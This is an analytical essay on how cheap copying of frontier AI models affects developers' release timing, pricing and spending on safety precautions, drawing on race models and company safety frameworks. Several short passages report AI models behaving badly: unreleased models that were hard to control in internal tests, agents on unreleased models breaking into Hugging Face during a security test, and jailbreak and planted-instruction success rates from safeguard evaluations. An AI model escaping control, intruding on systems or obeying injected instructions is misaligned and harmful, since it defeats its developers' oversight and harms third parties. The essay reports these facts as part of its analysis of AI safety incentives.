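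The real accounts are more complicated. Some of the $500 million a month would have come in without GPT-5, from subscribers who were content with older models. Staff and marketing costs also used up nearly all of the $500 million. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", but they point out that the research behind GPT-5 also helps with later models, and that a loss-making model can still attract customers and investors.

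Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that each model pays for itself, and gives the example of one that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million. Dubach (2025), in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, objects that models stop paying for themselves if open-weight rivals catch up within months. If the $200 million came in evenly over a year, the first three months would bring in $50 million, half the cost of training.

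### When a delay uses up the lead

Suppose the pioneer has finished its model, expects three months of exclusivity and is considering a two-month delay for testing. If the follower's progress doesn't depend on the release, the follower will be ready on the same date even if the pioneer delays. The delay then cuts the pioneer's exclusivity from three months to one and costs it $1 billion.

If the follower can't start work until it can study the released model, delaying the release delays the follower by the same amount. The pioneer still gets its three-month lead, only later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, receiving $1.5 billion two months late costs about $25 million. If the pioneer still replaces the model on the original date, it also loses the last two months of sales, when the margin is $200 million a month. Even then, the delay costs less than half as much as it would if the follower's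 schedule didn't depend on the release.

Most followers are somewhere in between. Let E be the exclusivity without a delay, d the length of the delay, and w the fraction of the delay that the follower has to wait out too. The pioneer's exclusivity is then

E − (1 − w) × d

If half the delay holds up the follower, a two-month delay leaves the pioneer with two months of exclusivity instead of three.

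Distillation makes w larger, because a follower can't collect a model's answers until it has access to the model. But the follower can pre-train its own model and build its practice tasks before the release, and it may already know from gossip what to aim for.

The pioneer's closest rivals catch up almost immediately. OpenAI, for example, matched Claude Fable 5.2 within about a week. Exclusivity ends when the first competitor arrives, so the closest competitor may matter more than the one that needs the least compute. Suppose one rival, working independently, will have its model ready in three months, while a copier needs four months from the pioneer's release. If the pioneer delays its release by two months, it gets only one month of exclusivity before the rival arrives. If the copier were the only competitor, the pioneer could delay by two months and still get four months of exclusivity.

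So when copying takes little compute, a pioneer can lose its exclusivity much sooner and still have little reason to hurry its release. The pressure to hurry comes mainly from competitors that do their own research.

### Releasing sooner

OpenAI has twice reacted publicly to a competitor's launch in ways that suggest it brought releases forward. On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman called DeepSeek an invigorating competitor and wrote, "We will pull up some releases." BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* reproduces the post and notes that OpenAI had already unveiled o3, its next reasoning model. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller version, on 31 January. But Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks, so R1 can hardly have moved its release by more than a few days. Altman also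 said that OpenAI would mostly keep to its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 was a bigger reaction, but it was to Google, which has plenty of compute and doesn't depend on catching up with less. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November. On 1 December Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune (2025) quotes his general rule: "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen."

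TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* relays a report by The Verge that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 up from later in December to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it.

OpenAI denied that the code red had set the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the extra resources had helped but the model had been in development for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Outside customers had been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman's memo.

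Both accounts can be true if OpenAI launched a nearly finished model a week or two early. A company surprised by a rival may not be able to do much more than that, since it can shorten final preparations but can't train a new model in a week. Even so, if a rival's lead costs $300 million a month, as in the example above, ending it two weeks sooner is worth about $150 million.

The releases after Kimi K3 fit the idea of a rushed response less well. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 within a month of K3's announcement, but Axios had mentioned when K3 was announced that Anthropic was already building Opus 5 and OpenAI was building GPT-6. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, then reported on 19 August that OpenAI was pausing development of some advanced models while it worked through possible misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend). If OpenAI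 had mainly feared losing its exclusivity to Moonshot, it would have sped up.

### Starting the next model sooner

A pioneer can also try to have a better model ready by the time the follower catches up with the current one. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole worked out when a competitor gives a leader reason to hurry. In their simplest case, two firms compete for a patent, each can see the other's progress, and only the winner earns anything. If the leader can match every effort of the firm behind, that firm has no chance of winning, so it drops out to save money. Even a tiny head start can be enough to make it drop out, and the leader can then take its time.

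A firm that is behind has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, either through a lucky discovery or by speeding up before the leader notices. In that case, both firms spend heavily when the gap between them is small.

On this theory, a developer that can only copy will never get ahead, so it gives the pioneer no reason to hurry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fit the leapfrogging case much better. Each does its own research and has models the others can't see, so none of them can be sure of its lead. Secrecy protects a company's methods from followers, but it also makes rivals more likely to assume the worst about its progress and speed up.

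Unlike in a patent race, the loser in AI can still sell its model, so even a pure copier reduces what the winner earns. This increases what the winner gains by releasing its next model. Suppose the current model and its successor would each earn $500 million a month while exclusive. Replacing the current model while it is still exclusive adds nothing, but once a follower has cut its margin to $200 million, a successor adds $300 million a month. The underlying effect, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is that a monopolist gains less from a new invention than a competitor would, because the invention partly replaces the monopolist's own profits.

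But if followers also copy the successor after three months, it adds only $900 million before then. Fast copying gives the pioneer a reason to release its next model sooner and leaves it less money to build one. A pioneer that released a better model every three months would never lose its exclusivity, but it could afford to spend at most $1.5 billion on each.

During the code red, OpenAI hurried out its next model but also moved people away from longer-term work. According to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had told teams to pause work on more general AI and on the video app Sora 2. Keegan suggests OpenAI also acted because it needed ChatGPT's revenue to pay for $1.4 trillion of deals.

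Anthropic's plans are a clearer example. In October 2026 the company filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, but this risk matches what the leapfrogging theory predicts for developers that are close together.

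### Keeping the best model back

A pioneer that withholds a model to stop followers learning from it gives up the sales, though it can keep some through a compromise such as selling to a few trusted customers. In the earlier example, a full release with three months of exclusivity earns $3.3 billion over the year before development costs. A limited release that kept followers away for the whole year would do better if it earned more than $275 million a month, or 55% of the full margin. It has no such advantage against a rival whose timing doesn't depend on the pioneer's release, because limiting the release doesn't delay that rival.

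Companies have limited access to several models in 2026, but they have given reasons other than slowing followers. The Information reported that in April Anthropic shared Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only with selected partners. OpenAI later offered GPT-5.6 to a small group first. Altman told staff that the federal government had asked for this and would approve each customer's access during the preview.

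*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) described a more serious case of withholding. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

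Fear of copying would explain only part of this. Mills reports that some insiders want the companies to stop training new models entirely, which is hard to explain as a way to protect a lead. Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. Siegler lists other possible motives for the slowdown that began in the summer: shutting out competitors, reining in spending before going public, and coping with a shortage of compute. Withholding a model for safety reasons also protects the lead from distillers.

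Withholding a model also doesn't hide everything about it. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Competitors can't train on that model's answers, but they now know that mathematics at that level is achievable.

In the clearest case of a pioneer withholding something because of followers, OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning but still sold access to the model.

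### Letting someone else go first

The cheapest response for a pioneer is to stop spending money to stay ahead. Suppose a follower in the example spends a tenth as much as the pioneer, or $500 million, arrives three months later and also earns $200 million a month for the remaining nine months. It makes a $1.3 billion profit, while the pioneer loses $1.7 billion. Every company would then rather follow, but if they all waited, there would be no pioneer to copy.

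Microsoft and Amazon seem fairly comfortable with following. Siegler reports that their chief executives have both said they are happy for others to lead at the frontier. They want to direct each customer to a suitable model at a reasonable price, whoever built it. The small amount of compute needed to copy frontier models is only one possible reason for this. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit from the frontier even when others lead. Both are also still trying to build frontier models, and their executives may be playing down the importance of leading because they are behind.

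The pioneers show no sign of investing less. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and thinks the company will need more. One explanation is that investors will fund losses now in the hope of much larger profits later. Sevilla and colleagues compare this with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. If a company expects AI to eventually do most of the economy's work, a $1.7 billion loss on one model is small compared with what it could earn by staying competitive.

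Another explanation is that being first has benefits that outlast the technical lead. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed evidence from many industries in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). They found good reasons to wait, since later firms can use the pioneer's research and see which technologies and markets work out. But they also found that pioneers can gain lasting advantages from technological leadership, early control of scarce assets, and customers' reluctance to switch.

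A technological lead of three to eight months offers little protection. Scarce assets offer more, because a follower with a good model still needs chips to serve it. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers soon after launching K3, while the American companies had already reserved enormous amounts of computing capacity. It is harder to say how much protection customers' reluctance to switch provides.

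### Prices after Kimi K3

Cheap followers have had their most visible effect on prices. 虎嗅网's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026) lists several price changes the American companies made in the weeks after K3's release.

| Company | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest | 80% cut |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra, mid-range | 20% cut |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, its best | 20% cut for input and 33% for output, for three months |
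| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | launched at half its predecessor's price, until January 2027 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5, mid-range | cancelled a planned 50% increase |

Opus 5 also cost half as much as Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* both describe the cheaper models as a response to Chinese competition.

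The companies gave other explanations. OpenAI said it had made its models more efficient to run, and Anthropic said it wanted business customers to have predictable costs. The two were also already competing with each other. According to 新智元's *Kimi逼得两大巨头改变定价？* (2026), OpenAI had lifted some usage limits and Anthropic had raised one by 50% in the same week K3 appeared.

The general price trend helps to separate these causes. Epoch AI reported in September that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, prices fall by about 26% in six weeks, which is roughly how long Sol had been on sale when OpenAI cut its price, so that cut needs no special explanation. Luna's price is much better evidence of a reaction to competitors, because an 80% cut equals about seven and a half months of the trend at once. Luna also faced the most direct competition from cheap Chinese alternatives.

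In China, by contrast, prices rose. 虎嗅网 reports that K3's output costs more than 3.5 times as much as its predecessor's, and that DeepSeek had announced a large price increase. A follower that gets close to the frontier can charge more, and one that is short of chips has little reason to use low prices to attract customers it can't serve.

### Whether customers leave

Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, argues that the frontier labs "will be fine" despite cheaper competitors. Downloading a model saves the cost of developing it but not the cost of running it, which grows with every customer. When K3 came out, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for it, while OpenAI charged $30 for Sol. Thompson notes that K3 reportedly needs far more tokens to reach an answer. If it needs twice as many, the output for each answer costs the same from either model. After OpenAI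 cut Sol's output price to $20, K3 would lose its price advantage if it used a third more tokens than Sol.

Customers also build their work around one supplier's tools. In a note on Anthropic, PitchBook's analysts estimate that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer. They put Claude Code's share of the business coding market at 54%, and say these customers have built it into their testing and compliance systems. ChatGPT's users also stayed fairly loyal when Gemini 3 launched. Altman said the launch had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

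Other customers split their work between models. About 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Claude Fable and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cursor, which makes a programming tool, compared two ways of building a web browser from scratch. Using only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost a little over $10,000, while splitting the job between Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. In the cheaper version, Cursor was still Anthropic's customer, but only for part of the work. A pioneer can therefore keep nearly all its customers and still lose a lot of revenue.

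Anthropic's sales suggest that this loss was not yet severe. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half more than in the previous quarter, even though K3 and the price cuts came early in the quarter. Growth had slowed, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to disappointing Claude models, customers' problems with Fable's data-retention rules and strong competition from OpenAI. Demand for AI was growing so fast that a company could lose market share and still sell much more.

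The pioneers' coming through R1 unharmed doesn't prove much either. Cloutier and colleagues think hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By August 2026 Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. If the pioneers' models would otherwise have done that work, the pioneers' margins will eventually fall.

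## How cheap following changes spending on precautions

Precautions are the testing, safeguards, security work and delay that a developer accepts to make its models less dangerous. They take time and compute, so they use up some of a pioneer's lead. When followers need little compute to catch up, that lead is shorter and leaves less time for precautions. But being first is then also less valuable, so the pioneer has less reason to take risks to get there first. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much the company in second place still earns and how close together the leading companies are.

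### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

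A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and its AI works safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the winner earns much more than the runner-up, e can be high even between companies that don't hate each other.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its payoff is then at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to challenge the leader as long as

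(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e, or up to 1 if Δ/e is larger than that, and still win.

The table works this out for two teams with an enmity of 0.8.

| | Lead of 0.6 | Lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Risk of disaster | 25% | 87.5% |
| Second team's payoff if it holds back | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Second team's best payoff if it challenges | 0.15 | 0.025 |

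If the leader with the large lead raised its safety to 0.9, the second team would get 0.18 by holding back and almost 0.3 by challenging. It would therefore challenge, cutting its own safety to just under 0.3 and winning. The risk of disaster would then be 70%, so the leader's extra caution would have made the outcome much more dangerous.

Δ/e is the safest equilibrium, but there are others. A losing team's own safety level doesn't affect its payoff, so the second team may cut safety further than it has reason to, and the leader then has to cut its safety too. If the second team takes no precautions, the leader's safety level can be no higher than Δ.

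### A shorter lead and a smaller prize

When catching up takes less compute, both Δ and e fall. The leader takes more precautions if e falls by a larger factor than Δ, and fewer if e falls by a smaller factor.

The earlier example of a pioneer's earnings gives a rough idea of which is more likely. In that example, the pioneer earned $500 million a month while its model was exclusive, and each company earned $200 million a month after a follower arrived. With a three-month lead, the pioneer earns $3.3 billion over a year and the follower earns $1.8 billion, about 45% less, so e is 0.45. With a 12-month lead, the follower earns nothing before the pioneer replaces the model, so e is 1.

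Suppose also that complete safety would take 15 months. A 12-month lead is then a Δ of 0.8, and a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.2. The table shows the leader's safety under three assumptions about what each company earns after the follower arrives.

| Monthly margin of each company after the follower arrives | Safety with a 12-month lead | Safety with a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.20 |
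| $200 million | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| $500 million, the same as before | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At $200 million a month, the smaller prize partly makes up for the lost lead, but safety still falls by almost half. Safety stays the same only if sharing the market costs the pioneer nothing, and in this example cheap following cannot make the pioneer more careful.

It could do so if the prize shrank faster than the lead. For instance, a company with a year's lead might sign up so many customers that no rival could win them back, while one with a three-month lead might gain little that lasts. If e fell from 1 to 0.1 as the lead fell from 12 months to three, the leader could choose complete safety.

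Developers can also reduce the prize without shortening the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for two teams with known capabilities between 0 and 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the average chance of a safe outcome from 33% to 58%. If only the gap between winning and losing changes, each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.44, so both have a reason to accept the smaller gap.

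### Rivals that start level

The model of Armstrong and colleagues starts with one developer already ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been within about a week of each other, so neither has much of a lead to give up for precautions. For companies this close, how much they would gain by winning may matter more.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies during a period in which AI increasingly does AI research. The period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use to make models stronger. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three companies' future earnings.

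In this model, a company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the total risk by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Risk here means cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period. The discount rate counts N times because each company bears only one Nth of the risk that its own speed adds. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Almost all of it comes from the contest for the prize.

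| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies, head start counts twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Two companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

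The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as illustrations, not estimates. The differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves. The companies slow down a great deal if catching up with less compute makes a head start count for less, but they speed up again if it also lets more companies compete at the frontier.

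Under the formula, if a head start counted half as much, the number of companies would have to more than double to cancel out the effect. The threshold would then be about 7.8% with six companies and about 8.5% with seven. This assumes, as Gan does in the main version of the model, that adding companies doesn't by itself add risk, though in real life it might.

Following is easiest when every company publishes its discoveries immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research moves all the others forward and raises the risk for all of them equally. In Gan's model, the companies slow down as much as if they had agreed on a common pace. In practice, however, companies publish with a delay, which brings back part of the contest, and they keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who can read what the companies publish.

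So a short lag between equals makes racing less attractive, but a short lead over a rival leaves the leader less room for precautions. When Moonshot or DeepSeek catches up using little compute, the prize OpenAI and Anthropic compete for gets smaller, but the gap between those two stays the same. Catching up with less compute is most likely to increase precautions in this situation, as long as the follower never becomes a serious rival for the lead.

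How much a smaller prize can reduce risk is uncertain, even within Gan's model. Removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common pace. If companies already had to bear the full risk they create, removing the contest would close only 39% of that gap.

### When safer methods lead to faster racing

Followers can copy safety methods as well as capabilities, so cheap following might make precautions cheaper for everyone. But developers may respond to safer methods by building AI faster.

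In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. But they speed up, raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the probability falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, the speedup cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain. Requiring every company to use 25% of its compute for safety, instead of 5%, lowers the probability to about 54%, even though the companies then put all their remaining compute into capability research.

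*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide their money between safety and performance. When the companies are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only if performance grows faster than safety as spending increases. In that case, cheaper compute makes them less safe. Falling training costs resemble a fall in the price of compute, so they should reduce safety where extra compute improves models more than it improves safeguards. If extra compute mainly helps with safety work, such as automated monitoring, cheaper training could increase safety.

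Two companies that can choose any speed from a continuous range can also get stuck in a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that it is easier for both to hold back when safety work progresses faster, the risk of disaster is higher, or the companies are more patient. But at intermediate levels of risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria. If risk rises linearly, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as capability possibly can. Better safety methods may therefore allow both companies to hold back but not be enough to make them do so.

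### Which effect is larger

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats precautions as a collective action problem. All companies may prefer everyone to be careful, but each fears losing out if it is careful alone. The paper identifies five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, a large benefit if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that doesn't cooperate when others do, and a large harm if nobody cooperates.

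When catching up takes little compute, a company clearly gains less by skipping precautions that its competitors take. If it skips two months of testing, it gets at most two months of extra sales, and competitors soon have the same abilities. It is less clear whether a company also loses less by being the only one to take precautions. A company that can catch up with little compute risks little by waiting. But a pioneer that needs a few months of exclusivity to pay for its research may not recover the money, even if it recovers the technical lead.

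Companies probably trust each other less when catching up takes less compute, because more of them, including some in other countries, can build dangerously capable models, and it is harder to check what each one does. A pioneer might trust its two closest competitors to test their models and still expect a third company to release a similar model without testing it.

Cheap following should increase spending on precautions when being first brings little lasting revenue, a company that falls behind can recover, and the number of serious competitors stays small. It should reduce that spending when a brief lead determines which company keeps the customers, or when a careful company has to fund its next model from what it earns before followers catch up.

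### How well the assumptions fit

The assumption of a single winner fits AI companies badly, because they earn money from each model and the race doesn't end when one of them reaches a certain level. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which companies share a market in proportion to their speed. Customers may find out that a company has skipped precautions and stop using its product.

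Suppose two companies share a market worth 10 per round, precautions cost each company 1, and skipping them makes a company 1.5 times as fast. If both take precautions, each earns 10/2 − 1 = 4. If only one skips them, it takes 60% of the market and earns 6, or nothing if customers find out. Skipping precautions is then more profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below one third. A final prize for the winner would raise that limit.

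Followers that need less compute to catch up could strengthen this kind of discipline by giving dissatisfied customers another good model to switch to. But customers can only punish carelessness they know about, and they may not care about risks that fall on other people.

Counting only the winner's safety is a more serious problem. In the worked case with a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the second team chooses about 0.15. If the second team later builds an equally powerful AI without changing its precautions, and either AI can cause a disaster, the chance that both work safely is 0.75 × 0.15, or 11%, so the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 89%. A team that has already lost may become more careful, but nothing in the model gives it a reason to. Followers' own precautions matter more when following is easier.

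The trade-off between safety and speed is real but probably not as simple as c − s. In July 2026, agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stronger security it then introduced caused "great cost and delays" to its research. But weak security had also slowed the company down, because it had to stop some of its work after the break-in.

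Companies also know less about each other's positions than the formula Δ/e assumes. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more usually makes the race more dangerous. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
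| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts back on safety precautions to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know how far along its rivals are would have to take the same risk in every case, even when it was going to win anyway. AI companies are somewhere in between, since they can compare released models on benchmarks but have to guess about unreleased ones.

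Secrecy looks worse when companies interact repeatedly. According to Gan, a 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep holding back, because each has to be able to see that the other has not secretly moved ahead. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they have no agreement to maintain.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence that people choose unsafe development more often when they are lagging. In its game, two players who were always careful earned 59 on average. A player who was always careless against a careful opponent earned 121.6 if no disaster occurred, and the opponent earned 5.4. Between two players who never change their approach, carelessness is the only equilibrium if the risk of disaster is below 51.5%, caution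 is the only one if the risk is above 92.1%, and either can persist in between.

If people take risks because they are behind, followers could become more careful when catching up takes little compute, since they would have another way to catch up. But a follower with a tenth of the pioneer's compute may always be behind, and so may keep taking risks. The experiment was also an idealised game, so its results may not apply to companies, where decisions pass through managers, lawyers and investors.

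### Clauses about competitors in safety frameworks

The leading companies have written rules about which precautions each level of ability requires. Some of these rules depend on what competitors do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes between High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical capability, which could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the model has Critical capability. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

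OpenAI may do so only if it rigorously confirms that the situation has arisen and judges that its change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The framework's stated reason for the last condition is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that the clause had drawn criticism, and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

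The conditions are easier to meet when followers need less compute to catch up. If a follower publishes the weights of a dangerous model with no working safeguards, almost any safeguard another developer uses is more protective. That developer can also more easily argue that its own dangerous model adds little risk, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can download the follower's.

Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's requirement to announce a change doesn't apply here, so a rival's carelessness might influence a decision without outsiders noticing.

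The competitor clause lets OpenAI relax its own policy, but the company must still obey the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European rules, states that OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards.

Anthropic has had a similar provision since October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and Anthropic's own model would add little to the danger. In that case, the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government for regulation.

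Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on this subject, "Commitments Related to Competitors". When the policy came out in February, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. According to Time, Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The appendix was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

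A promise to delay only when in the lead closely resembles Δ/e, because the precautions depend on having a lead to use up. It leads to the least precaution when several companies are level, as they roughly were in November 2026.

The new policy also weakened some commitments and added more reporting. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic describes its safety goals as "no hard commitments". Anthropic also publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the part its own models add. It could therefore report that the overall risk is unacceptable but that its own models add little to it.

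There seems to be no public record of OpenAI using its competitor clause, which it would have to announce. Anthropic's rewrite comes closest to a recorded effect of competition on precautions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". He was talking about competition in general, so his remark is weak evidence about followers that use little compute.

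### OpenAI's precautions in the summer of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its precautions even though its rivals were close. After the break-in at Hugging Face, and with early evidence that its model Astra might have Critical ability in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and required stronger isolation for risky research work. Monitoring its models took about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

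Precautions on this scale would use up roughly half of a lead like the one over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when it came out. On the rough relation used earlier, in which a tenfold difference in compute is worth eight and a half months, using 20% more compute for monitoring is worth about 20 days. This probably overstates the delay, because only part of OpenAI's compute needs monitoring. Adding the two-week pause brings the total to about five weeks. Keeping the largest run on hold could use up much more of the lead.

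In the simplest version of the race model, rivals who are level take almost no precautions. OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit that prediction. The company had other reasons to be careful, since a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and further delays, and it expected to need better monitoring and security for later models anyway. Despite the delay, OpenAI did not lose the lead at once, and Astra still held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early November.

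In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, so the competitor clause may change too.

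### How well followers' safeguards work

In September 2025, CAISI compared the safeguards of DeepSeek's and American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording prompts to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same R1 model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. DeepSeek has released several stronger models since, and these figures may not apply to them.

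Earlier independent tests found the same weakness in R1 and in other models. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models.

| Model | Share of harmful prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 86% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 26% |

Two American models did almost as badly as R1, but the most relevant comparison is with OpenAI's o1-preview, whose method R1 followed. Within a few months, DeepSeek had nearly matched o1-preview's reasoning ability, but not its resistance to misuse.

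Company practices show a similar overlap. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on safety. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, each got a D or lower, but xAI and Meta also got a D, and the best grade was a C+. Weak precautions are common among companies outside the top three, whether or not they are Chinese.

### Whether safeguards carry over

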